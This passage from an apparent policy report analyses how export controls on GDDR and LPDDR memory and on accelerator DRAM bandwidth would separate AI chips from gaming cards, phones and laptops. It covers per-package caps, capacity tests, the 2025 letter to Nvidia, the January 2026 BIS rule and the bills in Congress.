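A cap on package bandwidth would limit an accelerator only if its designer could not add packages. A card with sixteen GDDR7 packages at 28 Gb/s per pin has a total bandwidth of 16 × 112 = 1,792 GB/s, the same as an RTX 5090. If a rule capped stand-alone packages at 80 GB/s, or 20 Gb/s per pin, matching that total would take 1,792 ÷ 80 = 22.4 packages, so 23 in practice. Each package needs 32 data lines, so the bus would grow from 512 to 736 bits.

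The table repeats the calculation for other caps. The last column gives the area of the packages, at 168 mm² each, without the wiring around them.

| Cap per package (GB/s) | Highest pin speed (Gb/s) | Packages needed | Bus width (bits) | Package area (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 28 | 16 | 512 | 27 |
| 100 | 25 | 18 | 576 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 23 | 736 | 39 |
| 64 | 16 | 28 | 896 | 47 |
| 40 | 10 | 45 | 1,440 | 76 |

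The hardest requirement to meet is space along the edge of the processor die, where designers place the circuits that drive the memory pins. According to Nvidia, the RTX PRO 6000's processor has sixteen 32-bit memory controllers. The 80 GB/s cap would require seven more. TechPowerUp lists a die area of 750 mm² for the RTX 5090, which uses the same processor design. If the die were square, its perimeter would be about 110 mm.

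If each 32-bit interface takes up 3.5 mm of edge, which is a rough guess, 16 would use about half the available length and 23 nearly three-quarters. That would be possible but tight, since the chip also needs connections to the rest of the computer. Enlarging the die would help little, because the largest die that standard chip-printing equipment can make in one exposure, about 858 mm², has an edge only about 8% longer.

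A designer who ran out of room for memory interfaces along the edge of one die could use two smaller dies. With 24 packages, each die would have a 384-bit bus, the same width as the RTX PRO 5000's. The total bandwidth would be 1,920 GB/s, though the dies would need a fast link between them. The 40 GB/s cap would probably force designers to split the die, because 45 interfaces at 3.5 mm each would need 158 mm of edge.

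Board space is a smaller problem. Seven extra packages cover about 12 cm², and some of them can go on the back of the board. The slower signals also tolerate somewhat longer wires. The extra memory costs money but adds useful capacity. With 2 GB packages, the card would have 46 GB instead of 32 GB.

The effect on power depends on which memory the designer chooses. Micron's brochure gives 4.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for GDDR7 and 6.5 for GDDR6, which at 1,792 GB/s is about 65 watts and 93 watts. With GDDR7 limited to 20 Gb/s, the power for moving data would probably stay close to 65 watts, plus a little more to run the seven extra packages. Switching to GDDR6 would add about 29 watts, or 5% of the RTX 5090's rated 575 watts.

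If the rule capped package bandwidth but not pin speed, a memory maker could help designers avoid the cap without a wider bus by selling GDDR7 packages with two of the four channels permanently disabled. Each package would have 16 working data pins and deliver 56 GB/s at 28 Gb/s per pin, well under the cap. Thirty-two of them would fill a 512-bit bus and supply the full 1,792 GB/s, in the same arrangement as the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. For GDDR, a government would do better to limit pin speed directly, because under a limit of 20 Gb/s per pin the designer could not recover the lost bandwidth on the same bus.

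### Whether the substitution would deter a state

The 80 GB/s cap would be an inconvenience for a state designing a new accelerator, whose engineers could plan for 23 or 24 memory interfaces from the start. For a state with a finished 512-bit processor, the cap would delay the better card, because adding controllers means redesigning and retesting the die, which can take a year or more.

The state could use the existing processor in the meantime. Sixteen packages at 80 GB/s supply 1,280 GB/s, 29% less than before. The state would need about 40% more cards to generate the same number of tokens during decode, while prefill would slow down much less. That increase matters to a country short of processor dies, but 40% is an upper estimate of the cap's effect because a wider bus would recover most of the lost bandwidth.

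LPDDR offers another way around the cap, since Intel's card reaches 1,500 GB/s with packages that already fall below 80 GB/s. China can also make fast LPDDR itself. Killian (2026), in *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix*, reports that CXMT's memory will go into a Xiaomi folding phone, and Hardware Compass gives its speed as 10,667 MT/s. If CXMT's packages are as wide as Samsung's, they deliver about 114 GB/s. An export cap at 80 GB/s would then deny China some foreign LPDDR packages that are slower than CXMT's, although CXMT's output of LPDDR6 may be small at first.

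The cap would have more effect on GDDR7. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were the memory makers backing the standard when JEDEC published it in 2024, according to Smith and Shilov, so foreign supply matters more. But the cap would also cover the memory in every GDDR7 gaming card in the ranking. Gaming-card makers could add interfaces too, but a larger die and board would make each card more expensive, and their buyers care more about price than a state does. Lowering the cap to 40 GB/s would force accelerator makers into a serious redesign, but it would also cover 20 Gb/s GDDR6 at 80 GB/s and ordinary 64-pin phone and laptop memory at 68 GB/s or more.

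## Cutoffs by capacity and combinations of tests

A control on packages larger than 2 GB would cover the GDDR7 in Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 but not the GDDR7 in the RTX 5090. No cutoff on density, pin speed or package bandwidth can separate the two. As of late 2026, package capacity gives the best separation of any single test for graphics memory, although two gaming laptops already use the larger packages. A capacity limit does not work for LPDDR, because phones and laptops need large packages at least as much as accelerators do. The totals, card counts and threshold tests below are calculations from published specifications.

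### How package capacity limits total memory

A buyer may be able to run a 28 Gb/s package faster than its label, but nobody can store 3 GB in a 2 GB package. A finished processor also has a fixed number of memory connections. Each GDDR7 package normally takes 32 of them, or 16 if there are packages on both sides of the board. According to Smith and Shilov, the standard has no other way to raise capacity except larger packages. The most memory a processor can have is therefore:

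maximum memory = bus width ÷ 32 × 2 × capacity per package

The table applies this to a 512-bit bus, the width in both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000.

| GB per package | 16 packages, one side of the board (GB) | 32 packages, both sides (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 48 | 96 |
| 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 8, the standard's limit for one die | 128 | 256 |

The RTX 5090 has the smallest total in the table, and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB. Packages of 2 GB would be enough for a two-sided card with 64 GB, so a limit of 2 GB per package would still allow an accelerator with twice the memory of an RTX 5090. TweakTown's *NVIDIA could release RTX 5090 SUPER with 64GB GDDR7* speculates about a two-sided gaming card with that total, but attributes it to 3 GB packages.

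The designer of a new processor could recover the rest of the capacity by adding memory connections. Reaching 96 GB with 2 GB packages takes 48 packages and a 768-bit bus. A bus that wide would be a tight fit along the edge of a die as large as Nvidia's, but it would raise bandwidth by 50%.

The rule would have to count the capacity of the whole package, because Samsung makes a 3 GB package from two 1.5 GB dies. It would also need to cover bare GDDR7 dies, or a Chinese packaging firm could import 1.5 GB dies and package them in pairs. Controlling bare dies should burden few consumer firms, since makers of gaming cards buy finished packages.

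### What a limit would do to training

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. One common method uses 16 bytes for each parameter, or weight. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient (the correction that training computes for it) takes 2, and the optimizer state (a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics) takes 12. Training a model with 70 billion parameters this way therefore takes 70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB, plus memory for activations, the intermediate results of each layer.

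| Task | Memory (GB) | Cards with 96 GB | Cards with 64 GB | Cards with 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 70 billion parameters, 16 bytes each | 1,120 | 12 | 18 | 35 |
| The same, with the two statistics stored in 8 bits (10 bytes each) | 700 | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| The same as the first row, with the optimizer state in the server's DDR (4 bytes each) | 280 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Running DeepSeek V3 at four bits per weight | 335 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

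Limiting packages to 2 GB would raise the minimum from 12 cards to 18. The minimum would reach 35 only if designers also couldn't mount memory on both sides of the board. Developers could offset much of the increase with software. Storing the optimizer's statistics less precisely lowers the minimum to 11 cards of 64 GB, compared with 12 larger cards under the ordinary method. Moving the optimizer state to the server's own memory reduces the number of cards even further, but slows training because data has to travel back and forth.

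More cards also require more networking. Suppose each card stores a slice of the model and fetches the rest as needed. In each training step, a card receives the 16-bit weights twice and exchanges the gradients once, for about 3 × 140 = 420 GB, minus its own share. Total traffic per step is 4.6 TB with 12 cards, 7.1 TB with 18, and 14.3 TB with 35. The extra cards also share the arithmetic, so each step can finish sooner if the network is fast enough.

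These minimums matter most to someone adapting or running an existing model on a few cards. Pre-training needs thousands of cards for their arithmetic alone. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would require 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each card sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a developer would need about 7,300 cards to finish in 100 days. Even with only 32 GB each, those cards would together have more than 200 times the 1,120 GB the model requires. A capacity limit would leave less room for activations and make the work harder to divide, but it would not prevent the training.

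How much a capacity cutoff hinders inference depends on whether the operator is short of processors. Six 64 GB cards can hold DeepSeek V3, as four 96 GB cards can, and their total bandwidth is 50% higher, which speeds up decode. An operator with plenty of processors would therefore get faster decode for the extra money, but a state short of processor dies would have to use 50% more of them for each copy of the model.

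### Consumer products with 3 GB packages

Until 2026, the laptop version of the RTX 5090 was the only product in GeForce, Nvidia's consumer graphics line, that used 3 GB packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Adds 12GB RTX 5070 Laptop GPU to Address Memory Supply Constraints*. In April, *Conan Exiles Enhanced GeForce Game Ready Driver Released* (Burnes, 2026) announced a second, a 12 GB version of the much cheaper RTX 5070 laptop chip. Nvidia wanted to give laptop makers access to a separate supply during the memory shortage, since most GeForce products still used 2 GB packages.

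The table below uses bus widths and capacities from sources including NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 50 Series Laptops*. An asterisk marks an inferred figure.

| Device | Total GB | Bus width (bits) | Packages | GB per package | Covered by a limit of 2 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 512 | 32 | 3 | Yes |
| Rubin CPX, original design (cancelled) | 128 | 512 | 32* | 4* | Yes |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | 24 | 256 | 8* | 3 | Yes |
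| RTX 5070 Laptop, 12 GB | 12 | 128 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| RTX 5070 Ti Laptop | 12 | 192 | 6* | 2* | No |
| RTX 5080 Laptop | 16 | 256 | 8* | 2* | No |
| RTX 5090, desktop | 32 | 512 | 16 | 2 | No |

One RTX PRO 6000 uses as many 3 GB packages as eight of the 12 GB laptops or four RTX 5090 laptops. Nvidia does not publish sales figures for these products, but if laptop makers sold more than eight 12 GB laptops for each RTX PRO 6000, most of the packages in these two products would be in laptops.

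Desktop gaming cards have stayed below the limit partly because of price. *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that a 3 GB package costs two to three times as much as a 2 GB one, or about 1.3 to 2 times as much per gigabyte. The new gaming cards planned with these packages would have cost far more than Nvidia intended. *GeForce RTX 5080 mit 24 GB* (Schilling) described plans for a desktop card that would need eight 3 GB packages on the RTX 5080's 256-bit bus. In November, TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* relayed a rumour that Nvidia had cancelled the 24 GB RTX 5080 Super because of the cost of its memory.

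The supply of 2 GB packages may also be shrinking. According to TweakTown's *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7* (2026), Micron has stopped making both of its 2 GB versions. Samsung and SK Hynix could continue, but if they also moved to 3 GB, new gaming cards would have to use the larger packages. The 2 GB limit works now because 3 GB packages are temporarily more expensive. If their price fell, desktop cards could exceed the limit within one product generation.

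A limit of 3 GB per package would exempt every current gaming product, but it would also exempt the RTX PRO 6000. It would mainly stop AI cards from gaining memory through larger packages, which a leaker has forecast, according to TweakTown's *4GB and 6GB GDDR7 chips could enable 192GB workstation GPUs by 2027-28* (2026).

### Large LPDDR packages

The largest LPDDR packages also appear in consumer devices. Apple's Mac Studio probably uses 64 GB packages, while Nvidia's Vera seems to use 48 GB ones. A rule that covered only LPDDR5X would exempt the Mac Studio, which has LPDDR5, until Apple used LPDDR5X in a machine with that much memory. Phones have also used 24 GB packages, the same size as those in the largest version of Intel's accelerator.

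Accelerator makers could use narrower packages to avoid a capacity limit per package, just as they could to avoid a cap on package bandwidth. If Intel could not buy packages above 16 GB, it could still give its card 640 GB, more than its current maximum, by using forty 32-pin packages of 16 GB each. AMD's large-memory PC already uses 32-pin, 16 GB packages.

A cutoff based on capacity per data pin would stop designers from avoiding the control by changing how they divide memory into packages. For a whole device, capacity per pin equals total memory divided by bus width, regardless of the packaging.

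| Device | GB per package | Data pins per package | GB per data pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel GPU D-series, 160 GB | 8* | 64* | 0.125 |
| Flagship phone, 16 GB | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |
| Thin laptop, 32 GB | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |
| Intel GPU D-series, 480 GB | 24* | 64* | 0.375 |
| Large-memory PC (AMD) | 16 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Mac Studio | 64* | 128* | 0.5 |
| Nvidia Vera | 48* | 32* | 1.5 |

Only Vera has clearly more memory per pin than the consumer devices in the table. Its memory maker has to put many dies behind a few pins, which makes the package thick, expensive and poorly suited to a phone. A limit of 1 GB per pin would cover Vera's memory and spare those consumer devices. The rule would have to apply only to LPDDR, since some packages of ordinary server DDR5 have just four data pins and hold 4 GB or more.

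The same limit would hardly constrain an accelerator. Intel's card could have 1,280 GB and still comply. To keep the card below 160 GB, the limit would have to be under 0.125 GB per pin, which would also restrict all the consumer memory in the table. Huawei's Ascend 950PR might use even less memory per pin. If it has 32 packages of 64 pins each, one of the layouts that fit its specifications, each package holds 4 GB, a quarter as much as the package in a 16 GB phone.

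Capacity works better as a test for GDDR7 than for LPDDR. Phones and thin laptops have room for only one or two packages, so their makers want a lot of memory in each. An accelerator maker already needs many packages for bandwidth, so it can reach a large total with small ones. Gaming cards also need many packages for bandwidth, but games need much less memory than AI models do.

### Adding a second condition

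A rule can control memory that meets both of two conditions, or memory that meets at least one. Requiring both spares more consumer devices, but an accelerator maker can then avoid the rule by using memory that fails just one condition. Requiring only one makes the rule harder to avoid, but it then covers all consumer devices whose memory meets either condition.

Adding a speed test to the 2 GB limit for GDDR7 would do more harm than good. The 12 GB RTX 5070 laptop chip has 384 GB/s of memory bandwidth on a 128-bit bus, or 24 Gb/s per pin. A rule covering only packages that hold more than 2 GB and are rated above 26 Gb/s could spare this laptop if memory makers offered a 24 Gb/s grade. It would still cover the RTX 5090 laptop, whose memory runs at 28 Gb/s. But 32 of the 24 Gb/s packages would also give an accelerator 96 GB at 1,536 GB/s, only 4% less bandwidth than the server version of the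 RTX PRO 6000.

Combining a capacity test with a speed test looks better for LPDDR. A rule for memory with more than 0.25 GB per pin and a speed above 9 Gb/s would cover Vera and the 480 GB version of Intel's card. It would exclude every consumer device in the table above, because the phone and the thin laptop have exactly 0.25 GB per pin, and AMD's PC and the Mac Studio run their memory below 9 Gb/s.

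The rule would cover some other consumer devices, such as a laptop with 64 GB of 9.6 Gb/s memory on a 128-bit bus, which has 0.5 GB per pin. Intel could avoid the rule and keep all 480 GB by slowing the memory to 8.5 Gb/s, which would reduce its bandwidth by 11%. It could also keep the speed and limit the card to 320 GB. The rule separates most of the listed products as they are now specified, but accelerator makers could avoid it with little loss of performance.

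Error correction (ECC) adds nothing to a test of the memory package. NVIDIA lists its RTX PRO 5000 laptop processor with ECC, 24 GB of GDDR7 and 896 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 laptop processor has the same number of processing cores and the same memory capacity and bandwidth, but NVIDIA does not advertise ECC for it. The GDDR7 in both corrects its own errors and, according to Smith and Shilov, can report them to the processor. A rule based on ECC would therefore depend on a processor feature that the maker could turn off or stop advertising.

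A combination of module form and capacity would work better for server memory. If Vera has eight SOCAMM modules, each holds 192 GB, more than all the memory in AMD's large-memory PC. A limit of 128 GB per removable LPDDR module would not affect laptop modules unless they became very large, but it would restrict Vera to 1,024 GB across eight modules, a third less than now. Nvidia could avoid the limit by soldering the packages to the board, though a fault in one package might then mean replacing the whole board. Adding the limit of 1 GB per pin as an alternative condition would prevent this workaround, because it would cover the packages themselves.

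This combination of tests is the best available for LPDDR, but it covers memory that supports accelerators rather than memory inside them. A state that could not buy that memory could use ordinary DDR5 modules, which need more power for the same bandwidth.

### Computing inside the memory

Some memory makers have built DRAM that does part of the AI arithmetic. SK Hynix has developed a version of GDDR6 with small multiplying circuits beside the storage cells, and Samsung has worked on an LPDDR version. During decode, the memory can multiply the stored weights in place and send out only the results. Far more data can move inside the die than its pins could carry, so any test based on pin speed or package bandwidth would understate what the memory can do.

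Neither consumer devices nor today's accelerators yet use memory with built-in computing in any quantity, so a control on it would burden almost no one but would also cover almost none of the memory in accelerators. If phone makers adopted the technology to run language models, the control would start to restrict phones. GDDR7 dies already contain logic that calculates and checks error codes, so the rule should refer to circuits that multiply stored values rather than to any computing in the memory.

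The table summarises which differences a memory or accelerator maker could remove.

| Difference | What it depends on | Could a maker remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 GB per GDDR7 package | Number of storage cells | Only by giving up capacity or widening the bus |
| More than 1 GB per LPDDR data pin | Number and size of dies sharing the pins | Only by giving up capacity or widening the bus |
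| High rated speed | Testing and labelling | Yes, with a small loss of bandwidth |
| ECC on the finished card | Processor features and settings | Yes, without changing the memory |
| SOCAMM module | Board shape and connector | Yes, by soldering the packages down |
| Multiplying circuits in the memory | Circuits on the die | Only by giving up the function |

### The definition of advanced DRAM factories

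The US definition of advanced DRAM already combines three physical tests, on cell area, bit density and the number of through-silicon vias, but BIS uses it to restrict supplies to factories. The restrictions cover a factory if the DRAM it makes meets any one of the tests.

Cell area matters because smaller cells are harder to make. Each cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, and as cells shrink, a factory has to fit the capacitor into a narrower hole. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore controls tools that can etch holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. It also controls tools that coat even deeper holes with insulation.

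Measurements by Choe show why BIS had to loosen its first cell-area limit. Samsung's cells in the older 1y generation measured 0.0023 square micrometres, and Micron's measured 0.0024. Both were too large for the original limit of 0.0019, but the current limit of 0.0026 covers them.

If BIS applied these tests to shipments of memory, they would cover phone memory before accelerator memory. Samsung's 16-gigabit LPDDR5X die, at 36.7 mm², stores 0.44 gigabits per square millimetre, more than twice the limit of 0.20. Samsung's GDDR7 stores 0.19 on the older manufacturing process and 0.31 on the newer one. A 24-gigabit HBM3E die that fills the 121 mm² footprint of Micron's stack stores just under 0.20, because the vias and their surroundings take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells.

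The via count corrects this for HBM but would not help with LPDDR or GDDR, because makers usually connect those dies without through-silicon vias, whether the memory is for a phone, a gaming card or an accelerator. Even the mobile HBM that Samsung is developing uses copper pillars beside the dies, so it might have no vias to count. BIS can accept such broad tests for factories because it wants to limit China's ability to make any advanced DRAM, but an equally broad rule on shipments would cover most of the memory in new phones.

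### Separation by design

A government could also ask makers to create a difference rather than look for an existing one. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when gamers were competing for graphics cards with people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It sold gaming cards that detected mining and slowed it down, and offered separate cards to miners. A test version of Nvidia's own driver accidentally removed the limit from one card, and mining software recovered first part and then all of the lost speed in little more than a year.

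A limit on AI in gaming cards would face the same difficulty as the limit on Ethereum mining, and would probably be harder to enforce, because mining repeated one recognisable calculation, while AI models use matrix multiplication, which games now also use to improve their images. A state could also write its own driver, and a software limit in the card would not affect memory the state bought separately.

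Physical changes are harder to reverse. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7* relays a report about an RTX 5090 for China that keeps all the processing cores of the ordinary version but has only 24 GB of memory on a 384-bit bus. This cuts bandwidth by a quarter, to 1,344 GB/s. Nvidia made the change in the processor's connections, so the memory packages can be identical to those in the ordinary card. Buyers can restore capacity more easily. Workshops in China have rebuilt older RTX 4090 cards with 48 GB instead of 24 GB by moving the processor to a board with memory on both sides.

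Memory makers could prevent this kind of rebuilding by permanently disabling two-channel mode in consumer packages. This mode lets two GDDR7 packages share a 32-bit connection while the processor still uses the full capacity of both. Without it, a 512-bit processor could use only sixteen packages at full capacity. With 3 GB packages, it would have 48 GB instead of 96 GB, and the 70-billion-parameter training example would need 24 cards instead of 12. A government could then control only packages with the mode enabled, and gaming cards and laptops could move to 3 GB packages without becoming subject to the controls.

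No maker appears to sell such a part, but most gaming cards would lose nothing from it because they use each package at full width. One exception is the 16 GB version of Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, which has only a 128-bit bus and needs eight 2 GB packages in the two-sided arrangement. Its makers would need licensed packages until 4 GB packages became available.

The change would have to be in the die, because whoever designs the processor could reverse a setting that the processor sends to the memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would all have to take part. They might have a commercial reason to do so, because selling two versions of the same package would let them charge AI buyers more without raising the price for gamers.

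## Thresholds on the finished device instead of the memory chip

A government could leave GDDR and LPDDR packages uncontrolled and limit the total DRAM bandwidth of the processor that uses them. An accelerator designer can get around a cap on each package by adding packages, but every added package raises the total. Most consumer devices are also well below such a limit. The United States appears to have set one at 1,400 GB/s in 2025, while a flagship phone has 85 GB/s.

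The threshold tests and comparisons below are calculations from published specifications.

### The April 2025 letter to Nvidia

Until 2025, US limits on processors depended on TPP and on TPP per square millimetre of die. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia designed an accelerator for China, the H20, that stayed just under the limits. Tom's Hardware lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. A chip with the H20's TPP per square millimetre needed a licence if its TPP was 2,400 or more. Yet the H20's HBM supplied 4 TB/s, more than the HBM in the H100, which had far more computing power and which Nvidia could not sell to China.

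IFP, a think tank in Washington, argued that this was a mistake because the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which had become part of how developers train leading models. It suggested that BIS either restrict data-centre chips that share a package with controlled HBM or add memory bandwidth to its criteria for processors. The first option would have been simpler but would have exempted every accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR.

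The US government used bandwidth as a criterion when it told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for export to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, it cited the chip's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) and its possible use in supercomputers.

According to press reports at the time, a chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at least 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or at least 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. These limits remain unconfirmed, since BIS has not published the letter and Nvidia's disclosure gave no numbers. They are probably right, because members of Congress later put the same three figures into a bill, and Nvidia's next cards for China had just under 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

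The combined limit makes it harder to split one fast chip into two slower ones. Two chips with 1,390 GB/s of memory bandwidth each would pass the first limit. With a fast enough link, they could work almost like one chip with 2,780 GB/s. Under the combined limit, each could have only about 310 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth.

### The January 2026 rule

Nine months later BIS relaxed its policy with a much higher limit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip still needs a licence for China, but BIS now decides case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

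BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the limits. The MI325X is just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

The 6,500 GB/s bandwidth limit hardly matters for accelerators without HBM. A processor using GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s would need a 1,625-bit bus to reach it, more than three times as wide as the RTX 5090's. BIS counts bandwidth per chip, so Qualcomm's AI200 would exceed the limit only if a single processor had nearly all of the card's 7,400 GB/s.

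The rule's definition is more useful for a wider control than its numerical threshold. The definition counts all of a chip's DRAM, whether or not it is in the chip's package. BIS gives GDDR as an example of memory outside the package, and LPDDR on a circuit board also counts. A government can therefore limit accelerators without HBM and not have to legally define GDDR or LPDDR.

However, the definition leaves out DRAM that a chip reaches "remotely over an interconnect medium" if the maker already counts that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth, which avoids counting the same link twice. The January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth and only requires the applicant to report it, so a designer could lower the memory bandwidth total by moving some of the memory behind a separate controller chip. BIS could still refuse the licence after reading the figures. A rule without case-by-case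 review would need a combined limit on memory and interconnect bandwidth, like the one reported in 2025.

The exporter must also have an independent laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and "copackaged DRAM capacity" do not exceed the figures in the application. It can test a sample it chooses instead of every chip.

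This is a stronger check than reading a part number, and it suits products that ship in a few models to a few buyers. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. A laboratory can also measure the bandwidth of a finished card directly.

The test has two weaknesses for cards with GDDR, though. The laboratory measures memory at the speed the maker has set, which the buyer may be able to raise later. The capacity figure covers only memory in the same package as the processor, so an exporter need not report how much GDDR a card has.

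Another condition limits how many chips China can buy. The total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. The applicant must also show that the sales will not delay US orders and describe how the buyer will keep out prohibited remote users.

### The bills in Congress

As introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 December 2025, the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require BIS, for at least 30 months, to refuse all licences for chips above any of several limits. Three of the limits are on bandwidth: 4,100 GB/s for DRAM, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 5,000 GB/s for the two combined. Senator Ricketts's office (2025) said the bill targeted chips more powerful than those licensed at the time, which included the H20.

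The bill does not define interconnect bandwidth, so it is unclear whether the H20 itself would pass. The chip has 4,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth and 900 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's link between processors, for a total of 4,900 GB/s. BIS's January definition of interconnect bandwidth would also count the chip's ordinary connection to the host computer, which adds 128 GB/s. The total would then be 5,028 GB/s, and the chip would fail.

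As of June 2026, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, had recorded no action on the bill since its introduction. Congress has since concentrated on the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which uses the lower figures of 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 GB/s. A U.S. House amendment in June used the same figures.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has two tiers. A chip above any of the lower tier's limits would need a licence, and BIS would have to send Congress a certification at least 30 days before approving the licence. BIS would have to refuse licences for chips in the upper tier, which includes those with a TPP of 21,000 or more and many less powerful ones first marketed after 1 January 2026. The upper tier has no bandwidth limit, so a new GDDR7 or LPDDR5X accelerator with a lot of memory and modest computing power could still get a licence.

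Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) describes the Act as codifying the controls in the January rule. The Act would codify the rule's 21,000 figure, but it would be stricter than the rule for new chips. It would also end existing licences and temporarily block new ones.

Lawmakers have attached the Act to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered China's objections to the plan in July. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was not yet out, so the limits could still change.

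The January rule was still in force at that point. Faisal reports that Washington continued to consider H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped making the chip.

### What 1,400 GB/s would cover

A limit of 1,400 GB/s would cover only one current gaming card in the table below, the RTX 5090. The results assume no exemption for consumer products. The last column shows the results of a different test, which also counts memory capacity.

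| Device | Main use | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Total GB | At or above 1,400 GB/s? | Above 1,300 GB/s and 40 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | Consumer | 85 | 12–16 | No | No |
| Large-memory PC (AMD) | Consumer | 256 | 128 | No | No |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | Consumer | 819 | 512 | No | No |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | Gaming | 896 | 24 | No | No |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 960 | 16 | No | No |
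| RTX 5090D V2 | Gaming, for China | 1,344 | 24 | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 1,792 | 32 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia L20 | AI, for China | 864 | 48 | No | No |
| RTX PRO 6000D | AI, for China | 1,398 | 84 | No | Yes |
| Intel GPU D-series | AI | 1,500 | 160 or 480 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000, server | AI and other server work | 1,597 | 96 | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | AI | 1,600 | 128 | Yes | Yes |
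| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | Professional and AI | 1,792 | 96 | Yes | Yes |

No limit on a memory package's speed, bandwidth or density separates the products to be controlled from consumer devices as well as a limit on the finished device does. A pin-speed cutoff low enough to cover the GDDR7 in the RTX PRO 6000 also covers the GDDR7 in every gaming product in the table. The device limit spares the phone, AMD's PC, the Mac Studio and every gaming product except the RTX 5090. A phone using "mobile HBM" with 544 GB/s of bandwidth would also be far below the limit.

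Bus width explains which gaming cards exceed the limit. At 28 Gb/s per pin, a 512-bit bus carries 1,792 GB/s, which is over the limit, and a 384-bit bus carries 1,344 GB/s, which is only slightly under it. A 384-bit card with the 30 Gb/s memory of an RTX 5080 would have 1,440 GB/s and need a licence.

The limit also does not cover some hardware that Nvidia designed for AI. The L20, a data-centre card that Nvidia introduced for China alongside the H20, has 48 GB of GDDR6. At 864 GB/s, it has less bandwidth than an RTX 5080 but three times the memory.

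### Nvidia's cards for China

Nvidia almost certainly designed two cards to fit under 1,400 GB/s. One is the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card. The original RTX 5090D had the same 32 GB of memory and 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth as the RTX 5090, but less computing power for AI, with a TPP of about 4,750 instead of 6,700, because a limit of 4,800 applied. In August 2025, four months after the letter, Nvidia replaced it with the V2, which has the same computing power but only 24 GB of memory on a 384-bit bus. That is the widest bus that fits under 1,400 GB/s with 28 Gb/s memory, since one more 32-bit connection would raise the bandwidth to 1,456 GB/s.

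The lost bandwidth barely affects gaming. Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the RTX 5090D V2 about 5% slower than the RTX 5090, and only at high resolutions. He concluded that the restrictions matter mainly for running modern AI models. Decode should slow by about a quarter, in line with the bandwidth, and a model that takes up 28 GB no longer fits in the card's memory. Few package tests could limit AI users this much while affecting gamers so little.

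Nvidia could also have complied by slowing the memory on a 512-bit card to 21 Gb/s. The card would have had the same 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth and could have kept all 32 GB.

The other card, the RTX PRO 6000D, shows how much memory capacity a bandwidth limit allows. Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper AI chip for China* (May 2025) reported that Nvidia was preparing a Blackwell processor for China at a much lower price than the H20. This appears to have become the 6000D. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* says the card has 84 GB of GDDR7. With 3 GB packages on both sides of the board, that means 28 packages and a 448-bit bus. If its memory ran at the same speed as the ordinary server card's, its bandwidth would be 1,597 × 448 ÷ 512 = 1,397 GB/s. Press reports gave 1,398 GB/s, which is 2 GB/s below the limit.

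The 6000D has an eighth less memory and an eighth less bandwidth than the server version of the RTX PRO 6000. This mildly restricts inference. For a model that reads 60 GB per token, the maximum decode speed for one user falls from about 27 tokens a second to 23.

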